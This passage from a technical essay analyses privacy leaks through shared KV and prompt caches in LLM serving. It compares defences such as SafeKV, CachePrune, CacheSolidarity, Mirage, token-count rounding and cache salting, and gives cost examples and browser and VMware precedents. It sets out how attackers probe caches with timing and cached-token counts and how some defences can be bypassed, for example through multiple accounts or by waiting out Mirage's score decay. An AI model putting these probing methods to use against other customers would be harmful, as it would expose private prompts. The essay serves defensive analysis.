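Chu and colleagues describe two opposite triggers for this monitor. In their design, the monitor flags an entry when many customers suddenly use it after only one had before, which produces a high ratio. In their security analysis, it flags an entry when a few customers hit it repeatedly, which produces a low ratio. Their experiment used the low-ratio rule, and the attacker's results fell to chance once it took effect. But an attacker could keep the ratio high by spreading probes over many accounts, and a single membership test would be over before the monitor reacted.

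Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV in vLLM to compare it with their own defence, because the original code wasn't public. On a single A100, the small detector model competed with the main model for the processor and took 2.6 seconds on average. Cache entries stayed private until it finished, and the engine could evict them before anyone else had used them. SafeKV did much better on a larger server where the detector had its own processor. The rebuilt version protected 96.95% of prompts. It missed statements such as "I work in the only bakery in the city", which can identify someone without naming them.

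### CachePrune: cutting out the secret and keeping the rest

In an ordinary prefix cache, one private word near the start of a prompt prevents other customers from reusing anything after it, including a long public document. In *CachePrune*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom had also worked on the PromptPeek attack, tried to recover that reuse. In a public collection of search questions with web passages, they found that users had written only 8.8% of the text in each prompt. A standard detector marked 0.2% of the whole prompt as sensitive.

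CachePrune processes a prompt after the model has answered it:

1. A detector marks the sensitive tokens, which divide the prompt into segments.
2. In each segment, CachePrune looks for a stretch of at least 128 tokens that depends mostly on itself.
3. It marks the 25% of tokens in that stretch that depend most on earlier text. The engine will recompute these whenever it reuses the stretch.
4. When a new prompt arrives, CachePrune searches it for stored stretches, wherever they appear.

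The second step uses the weights that the model assigned when each token attended to earlier ones. For a stretch from token l to token r:

```
inside(l, r)  = total weight from tokens l to r on tokens within the stretch
outside(l, r) = total weight from tokens l to r on tokens before l

reusable if inside(l, r) > outside(l, r)
```

CachePrune chooses the stretch with the largest difference. Summing the weights separately for every possible stretch of an n-token prompt would take time proportional to n^4, but a table of running totals reduces this to n^2. The search in step 4 takes about 8 milliseconds for a 10,000-token prompt.

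Wu and colleagues tested the design on one NVIDIA H100 with the model Mistral-7B and 200 examples from each of three collections:

| Collection | Tokens reused | TTFT without sharing | TTFT with CachePrune | Answer quality, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 83% | 797 ms | 273 ms | 0.30 / 0.28 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 56% | 1,675 ms | 705 ms | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| QMSum (meetings) | 95% | 1,554 ms | 342 ms | 0.24 / 0.24 |

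The baseline is a server that shares nothing between requests, even those from the same customer, so the comparison doesn't show how much CachePrune gains over per-user isolation. The test also favoured CachePrune, because the researchers sent an almost identical request before each one, with only the sensitive words replaced. Answer quality fell slightly on two collections, whereas ordinary prefix caching doesn't change the tensors.

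No attack recovered a marked token directly. Another language model, used to guess the hidden words from the surrounding text, recovered 2.2% of them exactly and produced different words with the same meaning for another 6.4%. Words that the detector missed stayed exposed, and exact recovery rose as the researchers added more simulated misses. A stricter setting avoids that problem for user text by treating everything the user wrote as sensitive, but it reduces cache reuse.

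These tests did not measure another risk. If a document follows Maria Lopez's name, its tensors depend partly on her name, and CachePrune recomputes only a quarter of them before reusing them for someone else. KV-Repurpose reports that a family name appeared in an answer under similar conditions. A provider should test for this before it shares such segments between customers.

### CacheSolidarity: cutting off a prefix that strangers share

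CacheSolidarity, also known as PrefixWall, records who owns each cache entry and doesn't analyze the meaning of the text. When a second customer reuses part of a prompt, CacheSolidarity flags the last entry the two customers have in common. After that, other customers can reuse the text up to the flag, but beyond it they can reuse only their own entries.

Suppose the clinic's template is also available to other customers. As in the earlier example, the template fills blocks 0 and 1, and the patient's name is in block 2.

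| Request | Blocks 0 and 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic asks about Maria Lopez | miss, the clinic becomes the owner | miss, the clinic becomes the owner |
| Another customer asks about Peter Novak | hit, block 1 gets a flag | miss, that customer owns the new block |
| An attacker guesses Maria Lopez | hit | blocked, so the engine recomputes it |
| The attacker guesses Anna Weber | hit | miss |

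The last two requests look the same to the attacker. But if the attacker had guessed Maria Lopez before anyone else used the template, block 1 would have had no flag and the guess would have hit block 2. A wrong first guess sets the flag, so the attacker can't work through a list of names. Since the flag is part of the cache entry, it presumably disappears when the engine evicts that entry, which would give the attacker another guess.

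Pennas and colleagues prove that the attacker learns nothing about other customers' text as long as a probe doesn't hit the first entry of a prompt or an unflagged entry. The first entry is an exception because there is nothing before it to flag. In four public collections, 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first entry. A guessing model could recover a secret on the first attempt in 1.51% to 5.03% of prompts. These percentages are reassuring if the attacker has to guess the secret, but much less so if the attacker already has a name and only needs to check it.

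On average, CacheSolidarity came within 5% to 10% of a fully shared cache, and its checks added only 0.007 milliseconds per request. Some of the remaining loss comes from blocking the reuse of harmless text. For example, if two customers' prompts diverge halfway through a public document, the flag stops others from reusing the second half.

An optional part of the system turns the protection off when the response times for cache hits and misses overlap by more than a threshold the operator sets, as they can under heavy load. In a ten-minute test with one 13-billion-parameter model, no attack succeeded once the threshold was above about 60%. This option is unsafe for a provider that reports cached-token counts, because the counts reveal a hit however busy the server is.

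### Random noise and blanket delays

Adding a random delay to every response seems simpler than deciding what to share, but it works poorly. In the A100 test, a fully cached response took 32.8 milliseconds and an uncached one 149.6. Suppose the provider adds a random delay between 0 and 500 milliseconds to each:

```
average extra wait                      = 250 ms
time that caching saves                 = 149.6 - 32.8 = 116.8 ms
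share of hits faster than any miss      = 116.8 / 500  = 23%
```

Customers would lose more than twice the time that caching saves, and almost a quarter of cache hits would still be detectable. This ignores natural variation in timing, which would make hits harder to distinguish from misses. But an attacker could average several measurements if the victim kept sending the same text. Pennas and colleagues add that attackers have often found ways to amplify small timing differences in other systems.

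Delaying every hit until it looks like a miss is more effective, but Chu and colleagues argue that hits would have to wait almost as long as the slowest misses, which can be very slow. When Yan and Zhang delayed all sensitive requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, the TTFT of a harmless cache hit rose from 149 to 417 milliseconds. The provider still saves the computation, so it can serve more requests with the same hardware, but customers no longer get faster answers.

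The delay also has to apply to the whole answer. If the provider delays only the first token, the model keeps generating and the next few tokens arrive in a burst. Even without any delay, the gaps between later tokens can reveal a cache hit. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier given only those gaps reached an AUC of 0.90.

### Mirage: delaying only suspicious requests

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's own defence, keeps the shared cache running at full speed and delays responses only when a customer appears to be probing. An attacker who doesn't know a secret has to try many different endings after the same opening, so Mirage counts them:

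1. The operator decides which openings are sensitive. The safest choice is to treat a whole private service as sensitive.
2. Mirage keeps a score for each customer and sensitive opening. A new ending adds 1, and a repeated one adds nothing.
3. The score falls by 0.5% per second. As long as it is no higher than 1, responses arrive at normal speed.
4. Above 1, Mirage holds each response until a time that about 97% of misses would have met, plus a safety margin. It delays all later tokens by the same amount.
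5. If several suspicious requests arrive together, Mirage releases their responses in random order. This protects against attacks that use the order of the answers.

In the default configuration, the rule for a sensitive opening is:

```
new score = old score x 0.995^(seconds since the last request)
            + 1 if the ending is new

delay     = target time - actual TTFT, or 0 if that is negative
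```

Suppose an attacker guesses Peter Novak and then, ten seconds later, Maria Lopez. The first guess raises the score to 1 and gets an undelayed response. The score has fallen to 0.95 by the second guess, which raises it to 1.95, and Mirage delays the response. A score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1.

The target in step 4 is deliberately high. Yan and Zhang also tried delays that imitated the full range of miss times, which added 10 milliseconds on average instead of 35. But with these shorter delays, a classifier could distinguish hits from misses with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the longer delay.

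They tested Mirage with 500 synthetic medical prompts and versions of three published attacks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded without a defence and with Mirage, using the largest number of guesses they allowed:

| Model | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.4% → 0.2% | 59.4% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4% → 0.0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 81.8% → 0.0% |
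| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 67.6% → 0.0% |

Full isolation did about as well, but it was much slower under load. In the earlier test with 64 tenants at 16 requests per second, the median time to first token with Mirage was 611 milliseconds. That was about a third of the time with separate trees and 13% more than with a fully shared cache. For public text, Mirage stayed within 1.5% of the undefended server.

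#### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee is a minimum number of probes. Leaving out a small allowance for errors, it is:

```
probes needed >= f + (H - f) / d

H = bits of information in the secret
f = undelayed probes, assumed to reveal at most one bit each
d = the most that one delayed probe can reveal, in bits
```

Yan and Zhang estimate d at 0.06 from the AUC of 0.53. A random eight-digit account number contains 26.6 bits, so an attacker who gets one undelayed probe would need at least about 428 probes in total, compared with 27 without a defence. Testing one number at a time would take far more than either minimum, but the formula alone doesn't rule out a more efficient method.

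The guarantee also depends on Mirage classifying the opening as sensitive and counting all the guesses under it, and on the later tokens revealing nothing beyond what the first one does. The value of d is an estimate from particular classifiers, so a better classifier would weaken the guarantee. A broader set of classifiers that also used the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of up to 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model. By the same conversion, d would be 0.26 and the minimum would fall to about 99 probes.

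#### The first probes and the patient attacker

Yan and Zhang allow one undelayed guess because it is unlikely to match an unknown secret. This doesn't protect Maria Lopez from somebody who already suspects she is a patient. The operator can delay the first request too, but on the smallest model this raised the time to first token for harmless cache hits from 44 to 476 milliseconds.

Mirage scores each registered account separately and pools only anonymous traffic, so an attacker with 100 registered accounts could get 100 undelayed guesses. A single score for everyone would prevent this, but in a stress test it delayed 93% of harmless requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds.

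An implementation should also store past endings separately for each customer. The published formula stores them only by opening, so a literal implementation would treat another customer's exact copy of the clinic's prompt as a harmless repeat, because the clinic had already sent that ending.

The clinic's software sends hundreds of prompts an hour that start with the same template but end differently, and Mirage treats that pattern as an attack. Unless the operator exempts the clinic as trusted, most of its responses would be as slow as cache misses.

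An attacker can wait between guesses for the score to fall. In an idealised test that reset the score to zero before each guess and kept the victim's entry in the cache throughout, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang consider this scenario unrealistic because other traffic would push the entry out of memory during the long waits. Their argument is plausible for a busy server that keeps its cache in GPU memory, but less so for services that keep entries for 12 or 24 hours.

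#### Does Mirage hide the cached-token count?

Mirage doesn't hide cached-token counts that an API reports. Its guarantee covers only output timing, and Yan and Zhang exclude "token-count leakage" from their threat model. They don't specify which counts they mean, but nothing in the design changes the usage figures in a response. Mirage still serves suspicious requests from the shared cache, so an API that reports cached tokens would reveal to the attacker whether a request hit the cache, which the delay was meant to hide.

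### Rounding or hiding the cached-token count

Rounding the reported token counts makes it harder to recover a text one token at a time. If the API reports counts in steps of eight, an attacker may have to guess eight more tokens correctly before the count changes. This is why Sun and colleagues could identify only a few words from such counts.

An attacker can respond by guessing all the tokens in a step together. Suppose a secret has eight words of one token each, and the first step begins exactly where the secret does. The number of possibilities to check grows as follows:

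| Step | With 4 possible words per position | With 2,048 possible words per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8 x 4 = 32 | 16,384 |
| 2 tokens | 4 x 4^2 = 64 | 16.8 million |
| 4 tokens | 2 x 4^4 = 512 | 3.5 x 10^13 |
| 8 tokens | 4^8 = 65,536 | 3 x 10^26 |

Rounding to small steps therefore does little to protect a secret with few possible values, but even steps of two tokens make a large vocabulary much harder to search. Rounding does not stop a membership test on a long text, because the attacker already knows enough tokens to complete a step. Rounding works much like vLLM's blocks, and it also leaves response times unchanged.

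Customers use the same count to check their bills. Suppose a prompt has 2,006 tokens, the engine reuses 2,000 of them, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. In units of one normal token, the customer should pay:

```
exact count of 2,000:            6 + 0.1 x 2,000 = 206
rounded down to 1,920 (by 128s): 86 + 0.1 x 1,920 = 278
```

If the provider bills by the rounded count, this request costs 35% more. The difference is negligible for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, because rounding removes at most 127 of them. If the provider bills by the exact count but reports the rounded one, the customer pays the right amount but can't reproduce the bill.

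The price can also reveal how many tokens came from the cache. An attacker who sees a charge of 278 units for 2,006 tokens can calculate that (2,006 - 278) / 0.9 = 1,920 were cached. Sun and colleagues list prices, quotas and response headers among the ways in which providers expose reuse, so removing one field from the response is not enough. Reporting only daily totals would make individual requests harder for both customers and attackers to check, but an attacker could still send one probe a day from an otherwise idle account and read the result from the total.

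A better option is to count as cached only the tokens that the customer's own requests put in the cache. Bills would remain exact without revealing other customers' entries. Customers would lose the discount on text that only others had cached, although the provider would still save the computation. The provider would also have to hide the difference in response time, perhaps with something like Mirage. If it hid both signals completely, only the provider would benefit from the sharing, because customers would get neither faster answers nor lower prices from one another's entries.

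### Why semantic caches need separate indexes

A salt can't isolate customers in a semantic cache because, as Addagada points out, no salt makes two embeddings less similar. If an operator added a different salt to each customer's cache key, the similarity search would still find another customer's question.

To isolate customers, the operator has to partition the index, which is the collection of embeddings that the cache searches. Each customer can have a separate index, or all customers can share one index with a filter that limits each search to the entries of the customer making it. The filter has to apply before the search selects the nearest match. Otherwise, the nearest match may be another customer's entry, and discarding it may leave no result even though the customer has an entry that is only slightly less similar.

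Partitioning a cache of full answers adds more computation than partitioning a prefix cache, because each hit saves the model from generating an entire answer. If 1,000 customers ask the same question, the model has to answer it 1,000 times instead of once. An operator could reduce this repeated work by keeping a shared index of approved answers to public questions and searching it separately.

Yan and Zhang also adapted Mirage to semantic caches. This version counts how many different topics a customer asks about in quick succession, treating rephrased questions as one topic. They tested it on 40 medical topics, with real embeddings but simulated response times. Without the defence, an attacker could tell whether someone had asked about a topic in 99.2% of trials. With it, the attacker succeeded in 47% to 54% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.

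A delay is a weaker protection than a partition, however. The trigger requires several topics, so a single question about one person would get an undelayed response. The cache would also still return the stored answer, so if another customer's answer contained private details, the attacker would receive them however long the response took.

### The defences compared

The costs in this table are relative to a fully shared cache.

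| Defence | What it closes | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | reuse of text that the detector recognises as private | secrets that the detector misses | computing power for the detector, and a wait before customers can share text |
| CachePrune | reuse of marked words, while keeping the text around them | missed secrets, guesses from context, and possible traces of private text in reused tensors | detection work and slightly worse answers in two of three tests |
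| CacheSolidarity | repeated guesses after a shared opening | the first correct guess, and secrets in the first block | 5% to 10% of performance on average |
| Random noise | very little | hits that are still faster than any miss, and token counts | slower responses for everyone |
| Delaying every hit | timing differences, if the delay covers the whole answer | token counts | the speed that customers gain from caching |
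| Mirage | repeated timing probes | an undelayed guess per account, and token counts | slow responses for customers who send many different endings |
| Rounding the count | most token-by-token searches that rely on the count | membership tests and response times | less precise bills |
| Counting only a customer's own entries | token counts and prices that reveal other customers' text | response times | the discount on text that others cached |
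| Partitioning a semantic index | matches between customers | matches among people who share one customer's account | a new answer for each customer who asks a common question |

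## How should providers and deployers choose?

Providers should by default keep each customer's private text in a separate cache and share only prompt openings that they have registered as public. This usually sacrifices little of the benefit of caching, because different customers rarely send the same private text. Deployers should find out who shares their cache and protect any prompt that puts a guessable detail into a known template. The choice is harder when the software can't separate public from private text, because the operator then has to share everything or nothing.

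### Five facts to establish

1. Find out who shares the cache. If they may all read one another's prompts anyway, share it and stop here.
2. Measure how much reuse crosses between customers. If there is very little, isolate every customer and stop here.
3. Estimate how many values an outsider would have to try for each private field. If an outsider could list them, isolate the private text whatever it costs.
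4. Check which signals customers see. A cached-token count makes a leak urgent, because one request can reveal a hit. Response times alone leave more time to plan.
5. Work out who pays for the lost reuse. If most of it is public text, share only that text. Otherwise, compare the cost of isolation with the harm to the people whose prompts could leak, who are often not the ones paying.

For the first step, users billed to the same account don't necessarily belong in the same cache group. *Where the Savings Go* recommends one salt for each group whose members trust one another. The company that knows the groups has to pass them to the cache. For the clinic's assistant, that is the deployer or gateway, because the provider sees only an account.

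The second step requires more than an overall hit rate. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 workloads, assuming unlimited storage. WildChat conversations could reuse 74% of their cached blocks, and a set of document questions could reuse 71%. But the chats mostly reused their own history, while the document questions mostly reused text from other sessions. Reuse between sessions is only an upper limit on what isolation would lose, because those sessions may belong to the same customer.

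Published measurements of cache reuse between users vary. Chu and colleagues found 25.5% reuse between users and 7.1% within a user in ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found that hits between users were rare in production traffic at a large cloud provider. In its API trace, 97% of hits came from single-turn requests, largely because programs repeatedly sent the same built-in instructions. The production traces are better evidence for a provider with similar customers, but any provider can calculate the figure from its own logs.

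*Where the Savings Go* explains why it is so difficult for a provider in the fourth step to hide the signals while still sharing the cache. When a request hits the cache, every request queued behind it also starts sooner. Even if the provider delays the answer to a probe, an attacker can surround the probe with their own short requests and watch when those finish. On one vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, a single probe revealed whether a text of at least 256 tokens was cached, with an advantage of 0.98 or more. The advantage is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't.

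The paper also proves a general limit for customers who are subject to rate limits:

```
customer's gain from other accounts' text <= a constant x k x e

k = number of other accounts that wrote the text
e = leakage that the provider allows
```

If the leakage is zero, customers gain nothing from one another's text and only the provider keeps the savings.

### Three deployments in numbers

The following examples use invented traffic and these assumptions:

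- A million input tokens cost $2. Reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price and writing one costs 1.25 times, as in the WildChat calculation.
- All customers' prompts start with the same public opening, which ends on a block boundary. In a shared cache, the opening is always available.
- No two customers send the same private text, and every request writes its new text to the cache.
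- A customer's entries last until the final request in the table and then expire.
- The bills exclude generated answers, hardware and staff time.

| | Consumer chat | Coding agent | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opening | 1,500 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Private text in the first request | 400 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Each later request | repeats the conversation and adds 400 | repeats the session and adds 1,000 | replaces the private text with 150 new tokens |
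| Requests before expiry | 5 | 30 | 1,600 |
| Daily volume | 1 million conversations | 10,000 sessions | 500 clinics |

In the chat service, the five requests contain 2,000 tokens of new text and reread 4,000 tokens of earlier turns. In units of one normal input token, a conversation costs:

```
private text, either way:        2,000 x 1.25 + 4,000 x 0.1 = 2,900
opening from a shared cache:     5 x 1,500 x 0.1            =   750
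opening from the user's cache:   1,500 x 1.25 + 6,000 x 0.1 = 2,475

total with sharing:              3,650
total with isolation:            5,375
```

The same method gives these daily input bills:

| | Consumer chat | Coding agent | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | $7,300 | $3,013 | $492 |
| Only the public opening shared | $7,300 | $3,013 | $492 |
| Full isolation | $10,750 (+47%) | $3,197 (+6%) | $493 (+0.3%) |
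| No caching | $27,000 | $20,700 | $2,160 |

The first two rows are equal because the examples assume that private text never matches between customers. Real traffic will contain a few such matches, so the public-private split will usually cost slightly more than sharing everything.

#### Open consumer chat

Anyone who signs up can share this cache. Suppose that users see response times but not token counts, and that the operator pays for the computing. Of the 11,500 tokens that a conversation reuses, only 1,500 have to come from another user's entry, and those 1,500 are all public. Outsiders can rarely guess the free text that users write, although someone who has a copy of a document could test whether a user pasted it.

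The operator should share the cached opening of the prompt across users and isolate the rest by user. Free text rarely matches what another user has written, so keeping it in a shared cache is fairly safe but has little benefit.

If the engine can't split the cache, full isolation costs another $3,450 a day. It would cost 3.7 times as much as sharing if every user asked only one question. A short delay while the operator builds a split is easier to justify here than in the other two examples. The operator could also shorten the opening to reduce the cost of isolation.

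#### A coding agent with a long public opening

Developers from competing companies share this cache, and we assume that each pays for their own use and sees a cached-token count. The public opening of the prompt is long, but each session reads it 30 times, so cache isolation adds less than two cents per session. If sessions had only one request, isolation would add 58% to the cost.

Real agent traffic also reuses much of its own text. In the two production traces in *SMetric* (2026), more than 80% of cached data was reusable, and about 67% of the reuse happened within a session. Shared system prompts accounted for 18% to 20%, and much of the rest came from agents that started sub-agents with the same context. A separate salt for every session would prevent agents and sub-agents from sharing cached context, so one salt should cover all of a customer's sessions.

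An outsider is unlikely to guess unpublished code, but could test whether a leaked file is in the cache. The provider should share the cache only for the registered opening and isolate everything after it by company, or by team if teams aren't allowed to see one another's code. If the provider can't split the cache this way, full isolation is still the better choice at these session lengths.

#### A form-based medical or banking assistant

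The 500 clinics use the same software, so they all know the template. Suppose the patient's name is the only part of the private text that an outsider can't predict, there are 10,000 plausible names, and the API reports cached tokens. Trying every name once would cost an attacker about $6 and take 17 minutes at ten requests per second. Each request would show only whether a matching entry was still in the cache at that moment.

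Full isolation costs $1.38 a day for all 500 clinics combined, because each clinic sends a request every 18 seconds and keeps its own template in the cache. The software company should pay this and give each clinic a separate salt or workspace. If some staff aren't allowed to know who the clinic is treating, they need a separate cache too.

A small clinic would pay proportionally more without a shared cache. If it sends one request every ten minutes and cache entries expire after five, it never reuses its own cached template. Turning caching off would make its input bill 4.4 times as high as with a shared cache, but for 48 requests a day, the difference is only about ten cents.

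The same reasoning applies to the bank. If an outsider knows enough of the account number to narrow it to a million possibilities, trying them all would cost about $615 at the same prompt length and take 28 hours at ten requests per second. The expense and time are an obstacle to finding an unknown number, but not to checking a known one.

### What deployers can do on their own

Deployers can reduce their exposure without waiting for a provider to redesign its cache, but each measure has a cost.

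| Measure | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces or organisations | the provider isolates caches at that level | each one stores its own copy of the opening; Anthropic allows 100 workspaces, and extra OpenAI organisations require a request |
| Bring your own key | a gateway would otherwise pool its customers | each customer needs a provider account, and the gateway can't use its own credential as a backup |
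| Salt on a self-hosted engine | the deployer controls the server | each group has to compute the opening itself |
| No caching for sensitive calls | a few prompts would do serious harm if they leaked | the full input price and a slower first token |
| Unique identifier early in the prompt | the deployer controls only the prompt | extra tokens, lost reuse after the identifier, and possibly worse answers |

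The clinic's cheapest option may be to end caching just before the patient's name, if its API allows that. In the example, this also cuts the input bill by 12%, because the clinic no longer pays to store 150 tokens that it won't reuse.

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting the system prompt first, then a unique user or session identifier, then retrieved context and finally the user's text. Addagada points out that putting the identifier first would isolate almost the whole prompt, but would also prevent different users or sessions from sharing the cached system prompt.

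NVIDIA says the identifier doesn't have to be secret but should be hard to guess, contain no personal information and change periodically. Deployers should keep it secret anyway, because an attacker who learns it and can send raw prompts could reproduce the protected text. Giving each user an identifier allows more cache reuse than giving each session its own. Whenever an identifier changes, the server has to store the text that follows it again.

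The identifier also has to come before anything the application adds. In NVIDIA's example, a travel assistant appends the current date to the user's question. Another user can type the same question with different dates and use the response times to find out when someone asked it. Records that an application retrieves according to a user's permissions could be exposed in the same way.

### Two earlier decisions about shared storage

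#### Memory shared between virtual machines

VMware's software runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Its page-sharing feature saved memory by keeping a single copy of identical pages, including pages from different virtual machines. Researchers showed that one virtual machine could exploit this to recover an encryption key from another by measuring memory timings.

In late 2014, VMware introduced new controls and announced that upcoming releases would stop sharing pages between virtual machines by default. In *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing*, VMware called the attack impractical in real deployments, but it changed the default because it wanted products to ship with settings "as secure as possible".

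The remedy was also a salt. VMware's *Additional Transparent Page Sharing management capabilities and new default settings* explains that two virtual machines can share a page only if both the contents and the salt match. Each machine has a different salt by default, but administrators can give trusted machines the same one. VMware gave no average figure for the overhead in these notices. It warned that computers with heavily committed memory might slow down, and advised administrators to monitor free memory and add memory if necessary.

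VMware's default is also a good model for what should happen when nobody chooses a salt. It uses a unique identifier or a random value for each machine instead, so forgetting to choose a salt uses more memory but doesn't expose anyone. Under another VMware setting, machines without a chosen salt share with everyone, much as vLLM requests do.

#### Browser caches

Browsers store downloaded files to reuse them. Chrome used to look up a file by its web address alone, so one website could request a file and tell from the response time whether the user had visited another site that used it. Since version 86, released in 2020, Chrome's cache key has also included the site the user is visiting and the site of the frame that requests the file.

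Before Chrome partitioned its cache, Sharma (2019), in *Intent to Implement*, reported that the share of bytes loaded from the cache fell from 39.1% to 37.8% in early experiments. Chrome for Developers' *Gaining security and privacy by partitioning the cache* later reported that cache misses rose by about 3.6% and bytes loaded from the network rose by around 4%. The time until a page first showed content changed by only about 0.3%.

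These percentages don't transfer to LLM caches, where a shared opening can make up most of a prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the TTFT for a 10,000-token input could be up to 14 times as long without reuse. But the browser case shows that measuring real traffic can settle a dispute about the size of the loss. Operators of services that host common files had feared a large one, but the average effect was small.

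Chrome's developers initially refused to let public files opt out. Josh Karlin, who worked on the change, gave the example of an old version of a popular script. The file is public, but if only one major website still uses it, finding it in a user's cache reveals that the user visited that site.

In October 2025, Meenan (2025), in *Intent to ship*, proposed a narrow exception for a few hundred very common files. In a test with advertising scripts, the gains were statistically significant but very small. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the idea, and other critics noted that about 30% of the candidate files came from Google. Chromium's *Cache sharing for extremely-pervasive resources* sets out the rules for the exception:

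- Each entry must cover a public file that more than 100,000 pages used in each of the last six months.
- The list can have at most 500 entries and has an expiry date.
- The browser uses the shared cache only if the user also allows third-party cookies, which already permit tracking between sites.

LLM providers could adopt similar rules for public openings. An old version of a coding tool's instructions is as public as the current one, but if only one company still uses it, a cache hit points to that company. A provider should therefore stop sharing a registered opening once few customers use it. The threshold depends on the service, and Chrome's figure of 100,000 pages has no direct equivalent for LLM services.

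VMware and Chrome made separation the default and allowed exceptions for trusted groups or very common content. But this does not prove that every LLM provider should make the same tradeoff.

### Does sharing become unsafe at 31.6% attackers?

In August 2026, Addagada used a model from game theory to calculate when users should stop sharing a cache. The model compares a global cache with a separate cache for each session. Each choice has a benefit when the user meets honest users and a cost when the user meets attackers. If t is the proportion of attackers, the payoffs are:

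```
shared cache:     (1 - t) x 0.45 - t x 0.70
separate cache:   (1 - t) x 0.15 - t x 0.05

tipping point = B / (B + C) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.65) = 31.6%

B = 0.45 - 0.15 = extra benefit of sharing
C = 0.70 - 0.05 = extra harm from attackers
```

Addagada chose these four inputs and didn't derive them from measured savings or losses. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the result can move a long way:

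| Assumption | B | C | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| as published | 0.30 | 0.65 | 31.6% |
| ten times the extra harm | 0.30 | 6.5 | 4.4% |
| one-tenth of the extra benefit | 0.03 | 0.65 | 4.4% |
| both changes | 0.03 | 6.5 | 0.5% |

Addagada reports that the tipping point stayed between 24% and 40% in all tested configurations. That range corresponds to ratios of B to C between about 0.32 and 0.67, so the tests varied the ratio by only about a factor of two. Revealing a patient's name does far more than twice the harm of revealing a common question.

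The estimate of the extra benefit is also too high for many services, because the model's baseline is a cache that lasts only one session. A separate cache for each customer would keep much more of the benefit, and nearly all of it in the clinic example.

The model also wrongly treats harm as growing with the proportion of attackers, as if users met in random pairs. In a real shared cache, one attacker can probe every customer's entries. If 0.1% of customers are attackers, a random group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Having fewer than 316 attackers among those 1,000 customers therefore doesn't by itself make a shared cache safe.

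The formula is still useful because it makes an operator state how much it values speed and how much harm it expects. But the 31.6% figure comes from one set of inputs and isn't a safety threshold for real services.

### The case for tolerating some sharing

Isolation is sure to slow responses, but it may not prevent any real harm. No published study documents an attack on a real customer, and many prompts contain nothing that an outsider could guess or would want to know. In tests by Chu and colleagues, isolation increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. A provider near its capacity would have to buy more hardware or make all its users wait longer.

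Separate caches also affect small customers more, because a large customer can keep its own cache full while a small one may lose most of its reuse. In the discussion of Meenan's proposal, Rick Byers, who helps decide which features Chrome ships, made a similar argument about websites. He said that when someone visits several small shops built on the same software, a shared cache lets most of them benefit from the first visit, which slightly narrows the gap with one large shop. Byers admitted that the measured gains were small, but argued that Chrome could switch the exception off if attacks appeared, whereas refusing it would end the experiment.

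This is a strong argument for sharing public openings, which supply most of the benefit to small customers, but a much weaker one for sharing private text. If a provider turns off a shared cache after an attack, the attacker still knows that Maria Lopez is a patient. The provider may also never notice the attack.

### The case for isolation by default

The people at risk usually can't make the choice themselves. A patient doesn't know which gateway the clinic uses, and the clinic may not know that the gateway pools its customers. In the discussion of Sharma's proposal, Anne van Kesteren raised the same objection with website owners who wanted to mark their files as shareable, replying that it wasn't up to them to decide whether to reveal that a user had visited a site.

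Isolation also protects against attacks that nobody has found yet. Delaying suspicious requests works only if the defender knows where the saved time will show up, and *Where the Savings Go* found it in other requests. A salt prevents cross-customer cache hits, and with them the time savings an attacker could measure.

Defaults matter because many operators never change them. If isolation is the default and an operator forgets to configure the cache, they see a higher bill or slower responses and can investigate. If sharing is the default, the same mistake makes the service faster and cheaper, so the operator has little reason to look for it.

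The case for isolation is stronger for private text. An engine or gateway should therefore automatically give each authenticated customer a separate salt and refuse to cache a request if it can't identify the customer. Operators who run the engine only for themselves could set one common salt, as VMware's administrators can for machines they trust.
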